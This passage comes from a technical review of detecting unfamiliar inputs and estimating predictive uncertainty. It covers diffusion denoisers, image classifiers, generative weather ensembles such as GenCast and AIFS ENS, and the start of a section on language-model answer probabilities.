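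This may also explain why the radiotherapy system was less sensitive to blur than to other damage. Blurring removes detail, which should make an image easier to rebuild, but Kadhim and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Measuring the denoiser's uncertainty

Reconstruction error can miss differences between two distributions. Suppose every normal value is either −1 or 1, with equal probability, and every foreign value is 0. After noise with variance 1 is added, the best denoiser for normal values often can't tell which of the two it started from, so it outputs a value in between, close to the foreign value. Its average squared error is 0.39 on foreign values and 0.45 on normal ones, when the foreign values should have the larger error. The denoiser's uncertainty, measured as the variance of the possible original values given the noisy one, ranks them correctly, averaging 0.61 for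 foreign inputs and 0.45 for normal ones.

This variance is easy to compute from the denoiser because it equals the noise variance times the slope of the denoiser's output. In the example, the slope is 1 at a noisy value of 0, where −1 and 1 are equally likely, and only 0.07 at a noisy value of 2, which almost certainly came from 1. For images, the slope becomes a matrix. Its largest eigenvalues show how uncertain the original image is along the directions in which it is most uncertain.

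*EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds up the few largest eigenvalues at several noise levels. It estimates them by changing the noisy image slightly in different directions and measuring how much the denoised image changes. Over 12 pairs of image sets, its average AUROC was 0.834 with fixed settings and 0.869 with settings tuned on validation data, compared with 0.652 for plain squared error.

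The theoretical argument in *EigenScore* is weaker than these results. Shoushtari and colleagues write that a denoiser's average error is guaranteed to be larger on foreign images than on normal ones. But their proof compares two denoisers on the same images and shows only that D_p does no better than D_q on foreign ones. It doesn't compare D_p's errors on foreign and normal images, which is what a detector needs. *DUO*, also co-written by Shoushtari, provides the missing term.

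The detector, DUO, keeps the squared error and adds a second score. It changes the noisy image slightly in 32 random directions and measures how strongly one of the network's intermediate layers responds. Later layers can weaken this response before it reaches the denoised image. To choose the layer without foreign images, DUO rotates and flips normal ones and picks the layer that best distinguishes the altered images from the originals. It then puts both scores on the same scale, using their means and standard deviations on normal images, and takes a weighted average.

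The table compares DUO's AUROCs with those of EigenScore and DDPM-OOD, an earlier detector that rebuilds an image from many noise levels. Javid and colleagues report all the figures.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | DDPM-OOD | EigenScore | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.944 | 0.810 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.870 | 0.661 | 0.839 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.618 | 0.880 | 0.876 |
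| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.462 | 0.642 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100 | Celebrity faces | 0.496 | 0.427 | 0.544 |
| Average of 12 pairs | | 0.817 | 0.838 | 0.897 |

DUO has the best average and takes 0.28 seconds per image, compared with 9.48 for EigenScore. But it is still close to guessing when CIFAR-100 is the familiar set and faces are the unfamiliar one. DDPM-OOD does well on house numbers, where plain squared error fails. It also compares images with perceptual measures, and the formula for the gap applies only to squared error. The choice of measure can therefore matter as much as the reconstruction method. Neither *DUO* nor *EigenScore* tests whether its method finds abnormalities in medical scans.

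### Comparing detectors on the same diffusion model

A detector may look good because it uses a better diffusion model. *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) removed this advantage by running every detector on the same trained models, with the same image preparation and matching noise levels.

Their own method adds a little noise to an image, passes it through the diffusion network once and records the activity of two layers, without reconstructing the image. It then computes the mean and standard deviation of each channel's activity over the image. The score measures how far these numbers lie from their averages on familiar images, relative to their usual spread. This is a simple density model of a representation, like those that worked well on encoded photographs.

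The average AUROC over 12 pairs was 0.887 with one type of diffusion model and 0.916 with another, both trained on CIFAR-10. DDPM-OOD reached 0.550 and 0.559, although it needed 364 passes per image instead of one.

The comparison puts DDPM-OOD at a disadvantage. The familiar images were CIFAR-10, house numbers or faces in turn, but the diffusion model was trained only on CIFAR-10. When house numbers are the familiar set, there is no reason to expect the model to reconstruct them better than other images. The method of Rouzoumka and colleagues can adapt because it computes its averages from whichever set is familiar. The result is good evidence for using internal activity when only a ready-made diffusion model is available, but weaker evidence against reconstruction in a hospital that trains a model on its own normal scans. The comparison also left out EigenScore and DUO.

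Averaging each channel over the image discards information about where something unusual is. A hospital could use this kind of score to decide which scans to hold back, and a reconstruction to show reviewers where to look. Woodland and colleagues suggest using scores and reconstructions in the same way to explain the failures of other AI models.

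## Image classifiers: predictive uncertainty as a sign of an unfamiliar input

Many systems that need a warning about unusual inputs already contain a classifier. If the classifier responds differently to unfamiliar images, its outputs can provide the warning, so nobody has to train a separate model of the inputs.

### Confidence, disagreement and distance

A classifier computes a score z_k, or logit, for each class k. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

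p(k|x) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

If a classifier gives an image scores of 4, 1 and 0 for cat, aeroplane and truck, the probability of cat is 94%, while scores of 2, 1 and 0 make it 67%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed treating a low value of the largest probability as a sign of an error or an unfamiliar input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) gives the intuition that familiar inputs tend to lie further from the boundaries between classes than unfamiliar ones do.

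The probability itself can be misleading. A digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, but it usually gave real digits even higher values, so confidence still separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90.

An ensemble averages the probabilities of M networks, p̄(k|x) = (1/M) Σ_m p_m(k|x). Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained each network on all the data from a different random starting point. They measured disagreement as

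Σ_m KL(p_m ‖ p̄),

which is M times the epistemic part of the entropy. As with Choi and Jang's ensemble of flows, the hope is that the networks agree only on familiar inputs. When the researchers showed digit classifiers letters, the entropy of the average prediction rose as they added networks. The networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

The third signal is distance in the classifier's features f(x), the numbers in its last layer before the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean μ_c of these features for each class and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes. Their score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

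d²(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

If the features have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 5 in another, a deviation of 5 in the first direction adds 25 to the squared distance, while the same deviation in the second adds only 1. Like the version with a single bell curve for encoded images, this detector is a density model, but fitting it requires only means and a covariance. One reason to expect bell curves to work is that if the features of each class followed a bell curve with the same covariance, the class probabilities would have exactly the softmax form.

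### What these detectors achieve

On the pair of image sets that defeated Glow, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and house numbers as the unfamiliar one, Lee and colleagues reported these results for a ResNet classifier:

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.899 | 67.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 0.939 | 45.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance, all layers and adjusted images | 0.991 | 3.6% |

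The last version first changes each image slightly in the direction that reduces its distance and then combines distances from several layers, which separates the two sets further. Even plain confidence did far better than Glow's likelihood, whose AUROC on this pair was about 0.07. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) concluded that detection doesn't necessarily need a model of p(x), and described softmax confidence as a baseline still hard to beat.

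Modern classifiers do well on harder images. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a large network trained on a broad collection of images and finally on ImageNet. The lowest FPR95 was 1.2% for photographs of plants and 16.9% for NINCO, a set that its makers checked by hand for familiar objects. These figures somewhat overstate performance because the researchers picked the best detector for each set after seeing the results.

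### Uncertainty about the label

Li and colleagues argue that such detectors measure the wrong thing, even when they score well. For detectors based on confidence, they show that a classifier can be uncertain about the label of a familiar input and confident about the label of an unfamiliar one.

Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects and so have several valid labels. Li and colleagues used human annotations to identify these photographs and showed that classifiers are much less confident on them than on other ImageNet images, even though they are in-distribution. Confidence-based scores separated the multi-label photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar overlap between unfamiliar images and familiar images misclassified with low confidence,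 in classifiers trained on wrong labels.

Unfamiliar images can also produce confident predictions. ImageNet classifiers had much the same distribution of confidence on close-up pictures of striped surfaces as on ImageNet, and detection was close to guessing. Li and colleagues then measured FPR95 for 14 ImageNet models on three unfamiliar sets. The average FPR95 was 66.5% for softmax confidence and above 60% for each of three related scores. Larger models did better, but the largest, a version of DINOv2, still accepted 45% to 56% of ImageNet-OOD images as familiar, depending on the score.

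### Features the classifier had no reason to learn

Distance in feature space fails to flag an unfamiliar input if the features don't capture what makes it unfamiliar. Li and colleagues trained a network to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks). When they tested it on dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, because the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped those of cats. A network can learn to tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning features that distinguish cats from dogs.

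This case is extreme because the classifier has only three classes, and one with 1,000 classes has to learn much finer distinctions. But a detector can perform poorly even when the network has learned a feature that separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Suppose a network has 100 independent features, each with a standard normal distribution on familiar images, and unfamiliar images differ only by a shift of 3 in one of them. Distance from the mean has an AUROC of 0.97 using that feature alone, but only about 0.67 using all 100, because chance variation in the other 99 hides the shift.

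Li and colleagues found the same effect in real networks. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and directions chosen for one set of images made detection worse on others. They also trained a linear classifier on labelled features from familiar and unfamiliar images, and treated its remaining errors as the fewest that any feature-based method could make. That claim is too strong, because a nonlinear detector could do better, but the errors show that the two groups often aren't linearly separable.

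In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, a published response, Balachandran (2026) supports the critique's point about wasted features and calls the critique complementary to his own results. Those results began with a detector that scored an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents because the benchmark's "unfamiliar" class, memos, had been in the training data. After he removed memos and retrained the models, the AUROC rose to 0.911. An AUROC below 0.5 can therefore indicate a bad test as well as a bad detector. In 19 settings without this fault, however, a linear reader with access to labels separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without labels matched it.

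### Why more data can weaken epistemic uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty should grow where training data are missing, so it looks like a better signal of an unfamiliar input than the classifier's confidence. Li and colleagues object that it measures uncertainty about which model is right. Unlimited familiar data would remove that uncertainty, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist.

To demonstrate this, they took fixed features from an ImageNet network and trained a final layer to recognize aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. They estimated a bell curve of plausible settings for the layer's weights, rather than a single setting, and averaged the predictions over it. As they added training data, the bell curve narrowed and detection got worse, approaching the result for the single best setting.

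The experiment is convincing for a final layer, whose few weights are easy to estimate. It's less clear that the argument holds for whole networks. Unlimited familiar data would determine a flexible network's predictions on familiar inputs, but an ensemble of networks that agree on those inputs could still disagree on unfamiliar ones. Whether it does depends on how similarly the networks extrapolate, as with the letter I.

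However, *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (2025) reports that epistemic uncertainty distinguished unfamiliar objects in laser scans more clearly than predictive entropy did.

### Better density models that detect worse

Li and colleagues don't recommend generative models as the alternative. They fitted a bell curve for each ImageNet class to the features of a ResNet-50, as the Mahalanobis detector does, then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with one that treats all directions alike. This made the model fit familiar images worse, but it detected ImageNet-OOD images better at every step. Balachandran's explanation is that the Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in each direction. If unfamiliar inputs differ mainly in directions where familiar features vary a lot, this division shrinks the differences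 that distinguish them.

A one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues shows how a model that fits ordinary inputs worse can detect unfamiliar ones better. Suppose ordinary inputs follow N(0,1) and unfamiliar ones N(2,1), as in the pipeline section, where the density of a perfect model had an AUROC of 0.86. Moving the model's centre from 0 to −1 worsens the fit but raises the AUROC to 0.92, because inputs near 2 now look more extreme. If the unfamiliar inputs lie around −2 instead, the perfect model still has an AUROC of 0.86, but the shifted model's falls to 0.50. So a good fit doesn't guarantee good detection, but using a bad fit to improve detection requires knowing where the unfamiliar inputs will be.

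The researchers also trained normalizing flows of different sizes on celebrity faces and tested whether they could flag CIFAR-10 images as unfamiliar. The flows with the lowest likelihoods on faces did this badly, but beyond a certain point, further gains in likelihood made detection worse. Finally, they tried the Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet, using its denoising loss as the score. It did decently on iNaturalist's plants and animals but failed badly on close-ups of textures, which it could often denoise accurately without having trained on them.

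Despite these failures, likelihood has succeeded on representations. Ding and colleagues' diffusion models detected unfamiliar images well using DINOv2's representations, and better-fitting models detected them better. The Diffusion Transformer also operates on compressed images, but its compression, like MAE's training, has to preserve the visual detail needed to rebuild the picture.

Li and colleagues accept that the choice of representation matters. They imagine a data set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If cats and dogs are equally common, each breed of dog is 100 times rarer than each breed of cat, so a perfect model of the breeds makes every dog look unusual. A model of the two species would work better for detecting other animals. Their strongest claim, that generative models are unsuitable in principle, therefore applies to likelihoods computed without specifying what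 should count as unfamiliar. A well-chosen encoder supplies some of that information.

### Training on outliers

Engineers can also supply the missing information as examples. Outlier exposure adds a collection of unrelated images to the training data and teaches the classifier to be uncertain about them. With K classes, the loss is

average of −log p(y|x) over familiar images + α · average of −(1/K) Σ_k log p(k|x′) over outliers x′.

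The second term is smallest when the classifier gives every class a probability of 1/K. Li and colleagues applied this to a CIFAR-10 classifier, using α = 0.5 and part of a large photograph collection as outliers. Detection improved on most sets of unfamiliar images but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers.

The trade-off was lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 itself. Accuracy fell much more, by over 10%, on familiar classes in changed conditions, such as fog, blur or photographs from another source. This is a serious drawback, because for a driver-assistance system, for example, recognizing a truck in fog may well be more useful than flagging the fog. But the result comes from one small network and one set of outliers, and a different choice might reduce accuracy less.

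An explicit "other" class has a related weakness. The researchers trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly assigned bottles and cans to that class, since they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice. A set of training outliers, like the background models that Zhang and Wischik discussed, works to the extent that it resembles the outliers the system will meet, and *AP-OOD* (2026) notes that fully representative ones are hard to find.

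### Broad pretraining

A network trained on many kinds of images has features for far more than its final classes, which should help with Li and colleagues' dog example. They agree that such training helps, but in their tests of 54 models, detection on ImageNet-OOD improved sharply for models first trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD pictures come. The objects in those pictures were therefore not new to these models. EVA02-L had the same training, so its FPR95 of 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD probably overstates how well it would detect something new.

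Higher accuracy alone does not replace broader data. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods. Averaged over 21 detectors, detection of unfamiliar images improved as accuracy rose to 76%, the level of the standard version, then declined slightly at higher accuracies. Some methods that raise accuracy, such as training on blends of two images, compress the features and increase the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images.

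Broad features also work better for detecting images from other domains than for detecting new classes within the same domain. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) trains single-domain classifiers with guidance from a broadly trained "teacher" network. With a ResNet-50, this lowered the Mahalanobis distance's FPR95 on images from other domains from 25.6% to 13.9%. With the teacher's own features, it was 1.1%, but those features missed 81.2% of images from new classes within the domain.

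Rozumnyi and colleagues built a hard test of this kind from mistakes in ImageNet. They collected 655 validation images that show something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish, labeled "electric ray". The best detector for EVA02-L had an FPR95 of 65.0%, and no combination of model and detector in the study got below 51%. People had already mistaken these images for familiar classes, so the figures don't apply to new classes in general, but they show that lookalikes can be hard to detect.

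The same study shows what was missing. Some models can compare an image with any written label. For these, the researchers used a score that takes the image's total similarity to the 1,000 familiar names and divides it by its total similarity to those names and a list of other names:

s(x) = Σ_familiar a(x, t) / (Σ_familiar a(x, t) + Σ_other a(x, t)),

where a(x, t) measures how well image x matches label t. A low score suggests an unfamiliar image. The table gives FPR95 for SigLIP 2, the best of these models:

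| Other names on the list | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| None (best score from familiar names only) | 71.8% |
| General dictionary words | 68.9% |
| Close relatives of each class, suggested by a language model | 51.3% |
| The correct names of the unfamiliar objects | 6.0% |

The last row requires the answers in advance, so it can't be used as a detector. It shows that the model's features contain nearly all the information needed, and that the hard part is knowing what to compare the image with. In the pipeline example, q(x) provides that comparison. A language model's guesses recover only part of the benefit.

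### Catching wrong answers instead

Another reply is that a classifier only needs to detect when its answer is unreliable, whether or not the input is unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* takes this view and argues for judging a monitor by how well it discards incorrect predictions. By that standard, the monitor should flag an ordinary picture that the classifier gets wrong, but it doesn't need to flag an infrared picture of a cat that the classifier labels correctly.

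Softmax confidence is well suited to this goal. Krumpl and colleagues measured how well it and two other detectors separate different groups of images. One uses the distance to the nearest training features, and the other, GRAM, compares statistics from many layers with their usual values.

| AUROC for separating | Confidence | Nearest neighbours | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct from wrong answers, familiar images | 0.848 | 0.632 | 0.500 |
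| Correctly classified from unfamiliar images | 0.907 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Misclassified from unfamiliar images | 0.677 | 0.840 | 0.897 |

Confidence often doesn't distinguish familiar images that the classifier gets wrong from unfamiliar ones. This is harmless if the system refers doubtful images to a person, because both kinds should be referred. But an engineer who wants to know whether a new class has appeared or a camera has failed needs to tell them apart. GRAM is better for that purpose, but it can't detect errors on familiar images. A system could reasonably use confidence to decide which images to refer and GRAM to find the cause.

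This reply answers only part of the critique. Photographs with several valid labels may get a correct answer despite low confidence, so referring them wastes some effort but does little harm. Confident mistakes are more serious. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks, and it classified pictures of dogs as trucks as confidently as it did real trucks. A monitor for errors has to catch these images too. Suppose 10% of inputs belong to new classes, and a system uses confidence to decide which inputs to answer, with an FPR95 of 66.5%. Even if it classified every familiar image correctly, about 7% of its answers would be wrong.

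## Weather forecasting: predictive uncertainty from generated samples

For about three decades, weather services have estimated how uncertain a forecast is by making many forecasts at once (*AIFS-CRPS*, 2024). Small errors in the measurement of today's weather grow quickly, so a service runs its physics simulation from several slightly different starting states and measures how much the results differ. The set of forecasts is called an ensemble, and each forecast is a member. The usual benchmark is ENS, the 50-member physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

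A generative model can also produce an ensemble. It learns the distribution of future weather given present weather, and each sample is one possible future. The spread of the samples measures how uncertain the prediction is, not how unusual the input is. GenCast, a diffusion model from Google DeepMind, was the first machine-learning ensemble to clearly beat ENS at high resolution, according to *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025).

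### Drawing many futures from one present

*Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) presents GenCast, a generative model of global weather. Each weather state consists of 84 global maps of quantities such as temperature, wind and humidity at various heights, about 87 million numbers in total. The researchers trained GenCast on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, from 1979 to 2018. GenCast learned the distribution of the next state, 12 hours ahead, given the two latest states. Multiplying these distributions step by step gives the distribution of a whole 15-day sequence, as in an autoregressive model of images.

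To draw one sequence, the program does the following:

1. It fills a set of global maps with random noise.
2. A denoising network, which also receives the two latest weather states, removes the noise in 20 rounds. The result is a plausible change in the weather over the next 12 hours.
3. The program adds this change to the current state.
4. It treats the sum as the new current state and starts again with fresh noise, until it has taken 30 steps.

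Running the program again with different noise gives another ensemble member. One 15-day forecast takes about eight minutes on a specialized chip, and many can run in parallel.

A model that minimizes squared error would predict only the average of the possible futures, which may not resemble any of them. If the wind at some place is equally likely to blow at 10 metres per second from the east or from the west, the model would predict no wind, even though calm is not a possible outcome.

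The forecast probability of an event is the share of members in which it happens. If a cyclone reaches a port in 4 of 50 members, the probability is 8%. Because each member covers the whole globe, the same method works for combinations of events. Suppose two wind farms each have too little wind to run in 10 of the 50 members. The probability that both stand still is 20% if these are the same 10 members, but only 4% if the two calms are independent. A grid operator with only a separate probability for each farm couldn't tell these cases apart.

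### Scoring an ensemble

The actual weather happens only once, so we can't check a single forecast distribution directly. The standard solution is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For members x₁ to x_M and an observed value y,

CRPS = (1/M) Σ_m |x_m − y| − (1/2M²) Σ_m Σ_n |x_m − x_n|.

The first term is the members' average error, and the second gives credit for the differences between members. Lower is better, and for a single forecast the score is simply the absolute error. Here are the scores of two five-member temperature forecasts, both with a mean of 20 °C:

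| Members (°C) | If the temperature is 21 °C | If it is 26 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 16, 18, 20, 22, 24 | 2.6 − 1.6 = 1.0 | 6.0 − 1.6 = 4.4 |
| 19, 19.5, 20, 20.5, 21 | 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 6.0 − 0.4 = 5.6 |

The narrow ensemble scores better when the temperature is close to the mean and worse when it is far away. The CRPS is a proper score, which means that no distribution scores better on average than the true one. A forecaster therefore cannot improve their average score by overstating or understating uncertainty.

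The spread–skill ratio measures calibration more directly. The spread is the square root of the members' average variance, and the "skill" is the root-mean-square error of the ensemble mean (so a lower skill is better, oddly). Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) give the formula in *GenCast*, an earlier version of their paper:

ratio = √((M + 1)/M) · spread / skill.

The first ensemble in the table has a variance of 40/4 = 10, so its spread is 3.16 °C. The mean of five members has some sampling error, which raises the expected squared error from 10 to 12. If the members behave like the real weather, the skill should be √12 = 3.46 °C, and the ratio is 1. If the skill over many such forecasts were 5 °C, the ratio would be 0.69 and the ensemble would be overconfident.

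A forecast can have a ratio of 1 and still be poor. Fifty temperatures picked at random from past years on the same date would also have a ratio of about 1 in a stable climate, even though they include no information about today's weather. The CRPS would penalize them because their spread is wider than necessary.

### GenCast against the physics-based ensemble

Price and colleagues compared 50-member ensembles from GenCast and ENS over all of 2019, a year outside the training data. They used 1,320 targets, each a combination of a weather variable, a height and a lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks). GenCast had a significantly lower CRPS on 97.2% of the targets, and on 99.6% of those with lead times over 36 hours. The largest improvements were 10% to 30%. The 1,320 comparisons are not independent, because many targets are closely related, such as tomorrow's temperatures at two adjacent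 heights.

GenCast's spread–skill ratios were usually just below 1, about as good as those of ENS. To test whether the diffusion model was responsible, the researchers built a version with the same architecture that makes a single forecast, and created an ensemble by adding noise to its starting state. This ensemble matched or beat ENS on 82% of targets by CRPS, but it was consistently overconfident, and GenCast beat it on 99% of targets. Learning the distribution therefore gave a much more realistic spread than adding noise to the input of a single-forecast model.

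These calibration checks average over all kinds of weather, so they provide little information about extremes. For those, Price and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and its outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. GenCast scored significantly better than ENS on heat beyond the 99.99th percentile at all lead times, and on equally rare winds up to seven days ahead. The Brier score depends on both calibration and the ability to tell dangerous days from safe ones, so a better score doesn't prove that the extreme probabilities were well calibrated. For tropical cyclones one to four days ahead, GenCast's average predicted track was also about as accurate as that of an ENS forecast made 12 hours later.

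### When a small probability is worth acting on

Suppose a town can put up flood barriers for €5,000 and so avoid €100,000 of damage. If the probability of a flood is p, doing nothing costs p × €100,000 on average. The barriers are cheaper if p is above 5%. In general, it pays to protect when

p > C/L,

where C is the cost of protection and L the loss it would avoid. With 50 members, the town should act if at least three of them predict a flood.

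Relative economic value measures how much a forecast saves under this rule:

value = (E_climate − E_forecast) / (E_climate − E_perfect).

E_climate is the expense of the cheaper fixed policy, either always protecting or never protecting, and E_perfect is the expense of protecting only when the event will occur. Suppose the town has ten floods in 1,000 days. Never protecting costs €1,000,000, always protecting costs €5,000,000, and protecting only on flood days costs €50,000. If the town acts on 40 warnings and is protected during eight of the ten floods, it pays €200,000 for barriers and €200,000 for damage. The value is (1,000,000 − 400,000) / (1,000,000 − 50,000) = 0.63.

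A factory that must spend €50,000 to avoid the same loss would pay €2,200,000 if it acted on those 40 warnings, more than twice what it would pay if it never protected itself. It should act only when the probability is above 50%. Probability forecasts have the practical advantage that one ensemble can serve users with very different costs.

For extreme heat and wind one, five and seven days ahead, GenCast had a higher value than ENS at every ratio of cost to loss (C/L), except where neither beat the fixed policies. But these values are upper limits, because Price and colleagues tried every possible probability threshold for each ratio and reported the best result, to show what the forecast would be worth after perfect recalibration. A town that used C/L as its threshold might save less.

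A small ensemble can also miss events that matter to users with very low thresholds. If C/L is 1%, a user should act when even one of 50 members predicts the event. But an event with a true probability of 2% would appear in none of the 50 members 36% of the time.

### Later models

GenCast is no longer Google's latest weather model, and the main operational systems have moved away from diffusion. ECMWF put its machine-learning ensemble, AIFS ENS, into service in July 2025. It uses about a thousandth of the energy of the physics-based system. ECMWF introduced the current version, v2, on 12 May 2026. It produces 51 forecasts of 15 days four times a day. ECMWF tentatively planned version 3 for the last quarter of 2026.

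AIFS ENS uses the CRPS, or a close variant of it, as its training loss. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* explains that training injects random noise into the network, which learns to turn that noise into realistic differences between forecasts. The first term of the CRPS penalises members for being far from what happened, and the second rewards them for differing from each other, which keeps them from all becoming the same. Google's WeatherNext 2, released in November 2025, uses a similar method and is eight times faster than GenCast, according to Google.

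Google's current model is WeatherNext 3, released in September 2026. It makes 64 forecasts and updates them every hour with new satellite images. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with AIFS ENS v2 from 1 July to 11 August 2026. WeatherNext 3's CRPS for the upper atmosphere was about 10% lower on average in the first week of the forecasts, though six weeks is a short test.

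A drawback of the CRPS as a training loss is that it scores each place and time separately, so a model can score well even if the values in a single ensemble member don't fit together well. Rasp and colleagues found faint hexagonal patterns in individual rain maps and sudden temperature jumps every six hours. These flaws hardly affect the probability of rain in one town, but they could matter to someone who needs a realistic sequence of events. Diffusion models learn the joint distribution directly, and researchers are still developing them. *ArchesWeatherGen* (Couairon, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model of this family beat ENS on all the headline variables of a standard benchmark.

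### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A model uses its errors during training to learn how wide its spread should be. Rasp and colleagues point out that these errors are smaller than its errors on new data, so the spread tends to be too narrow. To compensate, WeatherNext 3 switches off different random parts of the network for each ensemble member. Even so, its ensembles for cyclone strength and size were generally too narrow, more so than those of WeatherNext 2.

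A change in the input data can also make forecasts worse, even when the weather is ordinary. ECMWF found that the first version of AIFS ENS did worse when it started from data produced by an updated physics model, so ECMWF had to upgrade both systems on the same day. The change in starting data is a covariate shift, like the change to an infrared camera.

Weather beyond anything in the training data is a harder test. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained versions of FourCastNet, a machine-learning weather model, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed every sample in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. For a control version,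 they removed the same number of samples at random but kept the strong storms. They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

One of these was Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 140 km/h in a day in 2023. Sun and colleagues made 255 forecasts with each version of the model. Almost all of the forecasts from the versions trained on the full data and the control data fell below 970 hPa, the study's threshold for Category 5. All 255 forecasts from the version trained without strong storms stayed above 980 hPa, and the researchers describe this version as "giving no signal that its forecast is inaccurate". The results for the other storms were similar.

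The model trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and cyclone tracks, so ordinary test scores would not have revealed the problem.

FourCastNet is not a generative model. It gives a single forecast for each starting state, and the 255 forecasts came from running each of five separately trained networks from 51 slightly different starting states. The ensemble had some spread, but every member was wrong in the same direction, like the two classifiers that both confidently mislabelled an aeroplane. The experiment did not test whether a generative model such as GenCast would do better, but there is little reason to expect it to, because diffusion training and the CRPS both favour samples that resemble the training data, and these data would contain no such storms.

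Checking the input would help only some of the time. When Sun and colleagues started the forecasts a day after a storm had strengthened past 988 hPa, the starting state was unlike anything in training, and a density model might have flagged it. When they started a day before, the storm's strength was still familiar from training, so a check at the start would probably have found nothing wrong. Those forecasts showed some skill on the first day, then failed as the real storm grew stronger.

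The model didn't need examples from the same ocean, however. Versions that lacked strong storms from just one basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific, did much better in that basin and predicted that all the tested storms would intensify. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure had not helped, probably because they draw their energy from a different process. Whether a storm counts as familiar thus depends more on its physics than on its location or lowest pressure.

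*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tests probabilistic models on 178 tropical cyclones. For the 2025 storms, the researchers converted the ensemble members' predicted positions into a probability density and measured the density at each storm's actual position. FGN, the method behind WeatherNext 2, beat ENS on about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare, and an operational version of GenCast beat ENS on 78%.

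Both models still tended to predict peak winds that were too weak, and their ensembles had calibration errors. Users who applied the cost–loss rule to uncorrected probabilities of extreme wind would therefore probably take protective action too rarely. Both models had also trained on strong cyclones, so their accurate tracks don't resolve the problem Sun and colleagues found, especially since the restricted model in that study also predicted tracks well. A direct test would be to retrain a generative model without Category 3 to 5 storms and check whether its ensemble spread widens as a storm's central pressure falls below 988 hPa.

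## Language models: deciding when to answer

A language model generates text from a probability distribution, so we can sample its answer to a question many times. If the answers disagree, at least some of them are probably wrong, and a program can withhold them or refer the question to a person. But answers are hard to compare, because two of them can use different words and mean the same thing.

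### What the probability of an answer measures

Language models are usually autoregressive and generate one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of an answer y to a prompt x is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This is the chance that the model produces exactly this string of words, which can be very different from the chance that the answer is true. For one thing, it falls with length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 10 tokens has a probability of 35% and one of 50 tokens has 0.5%, though the model is equally sure of each token in both. The usual remedy is to average over the T tokens, which gives the perplexity,

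perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(y_t | earlier tokens, x)).

Lower means more likely, and both answers have a perplexity of 1.11.

Averaging doesn't help with paraphrases, which divide the probability of an answer among many strings. Suppose a model gives the capital of France as Paris 80% of the time, in eight equally common wordings, and as Lyon 20% of the time, always in the same words. Each correct string has a probability of 10%, so the most likely string is the wrong answer.

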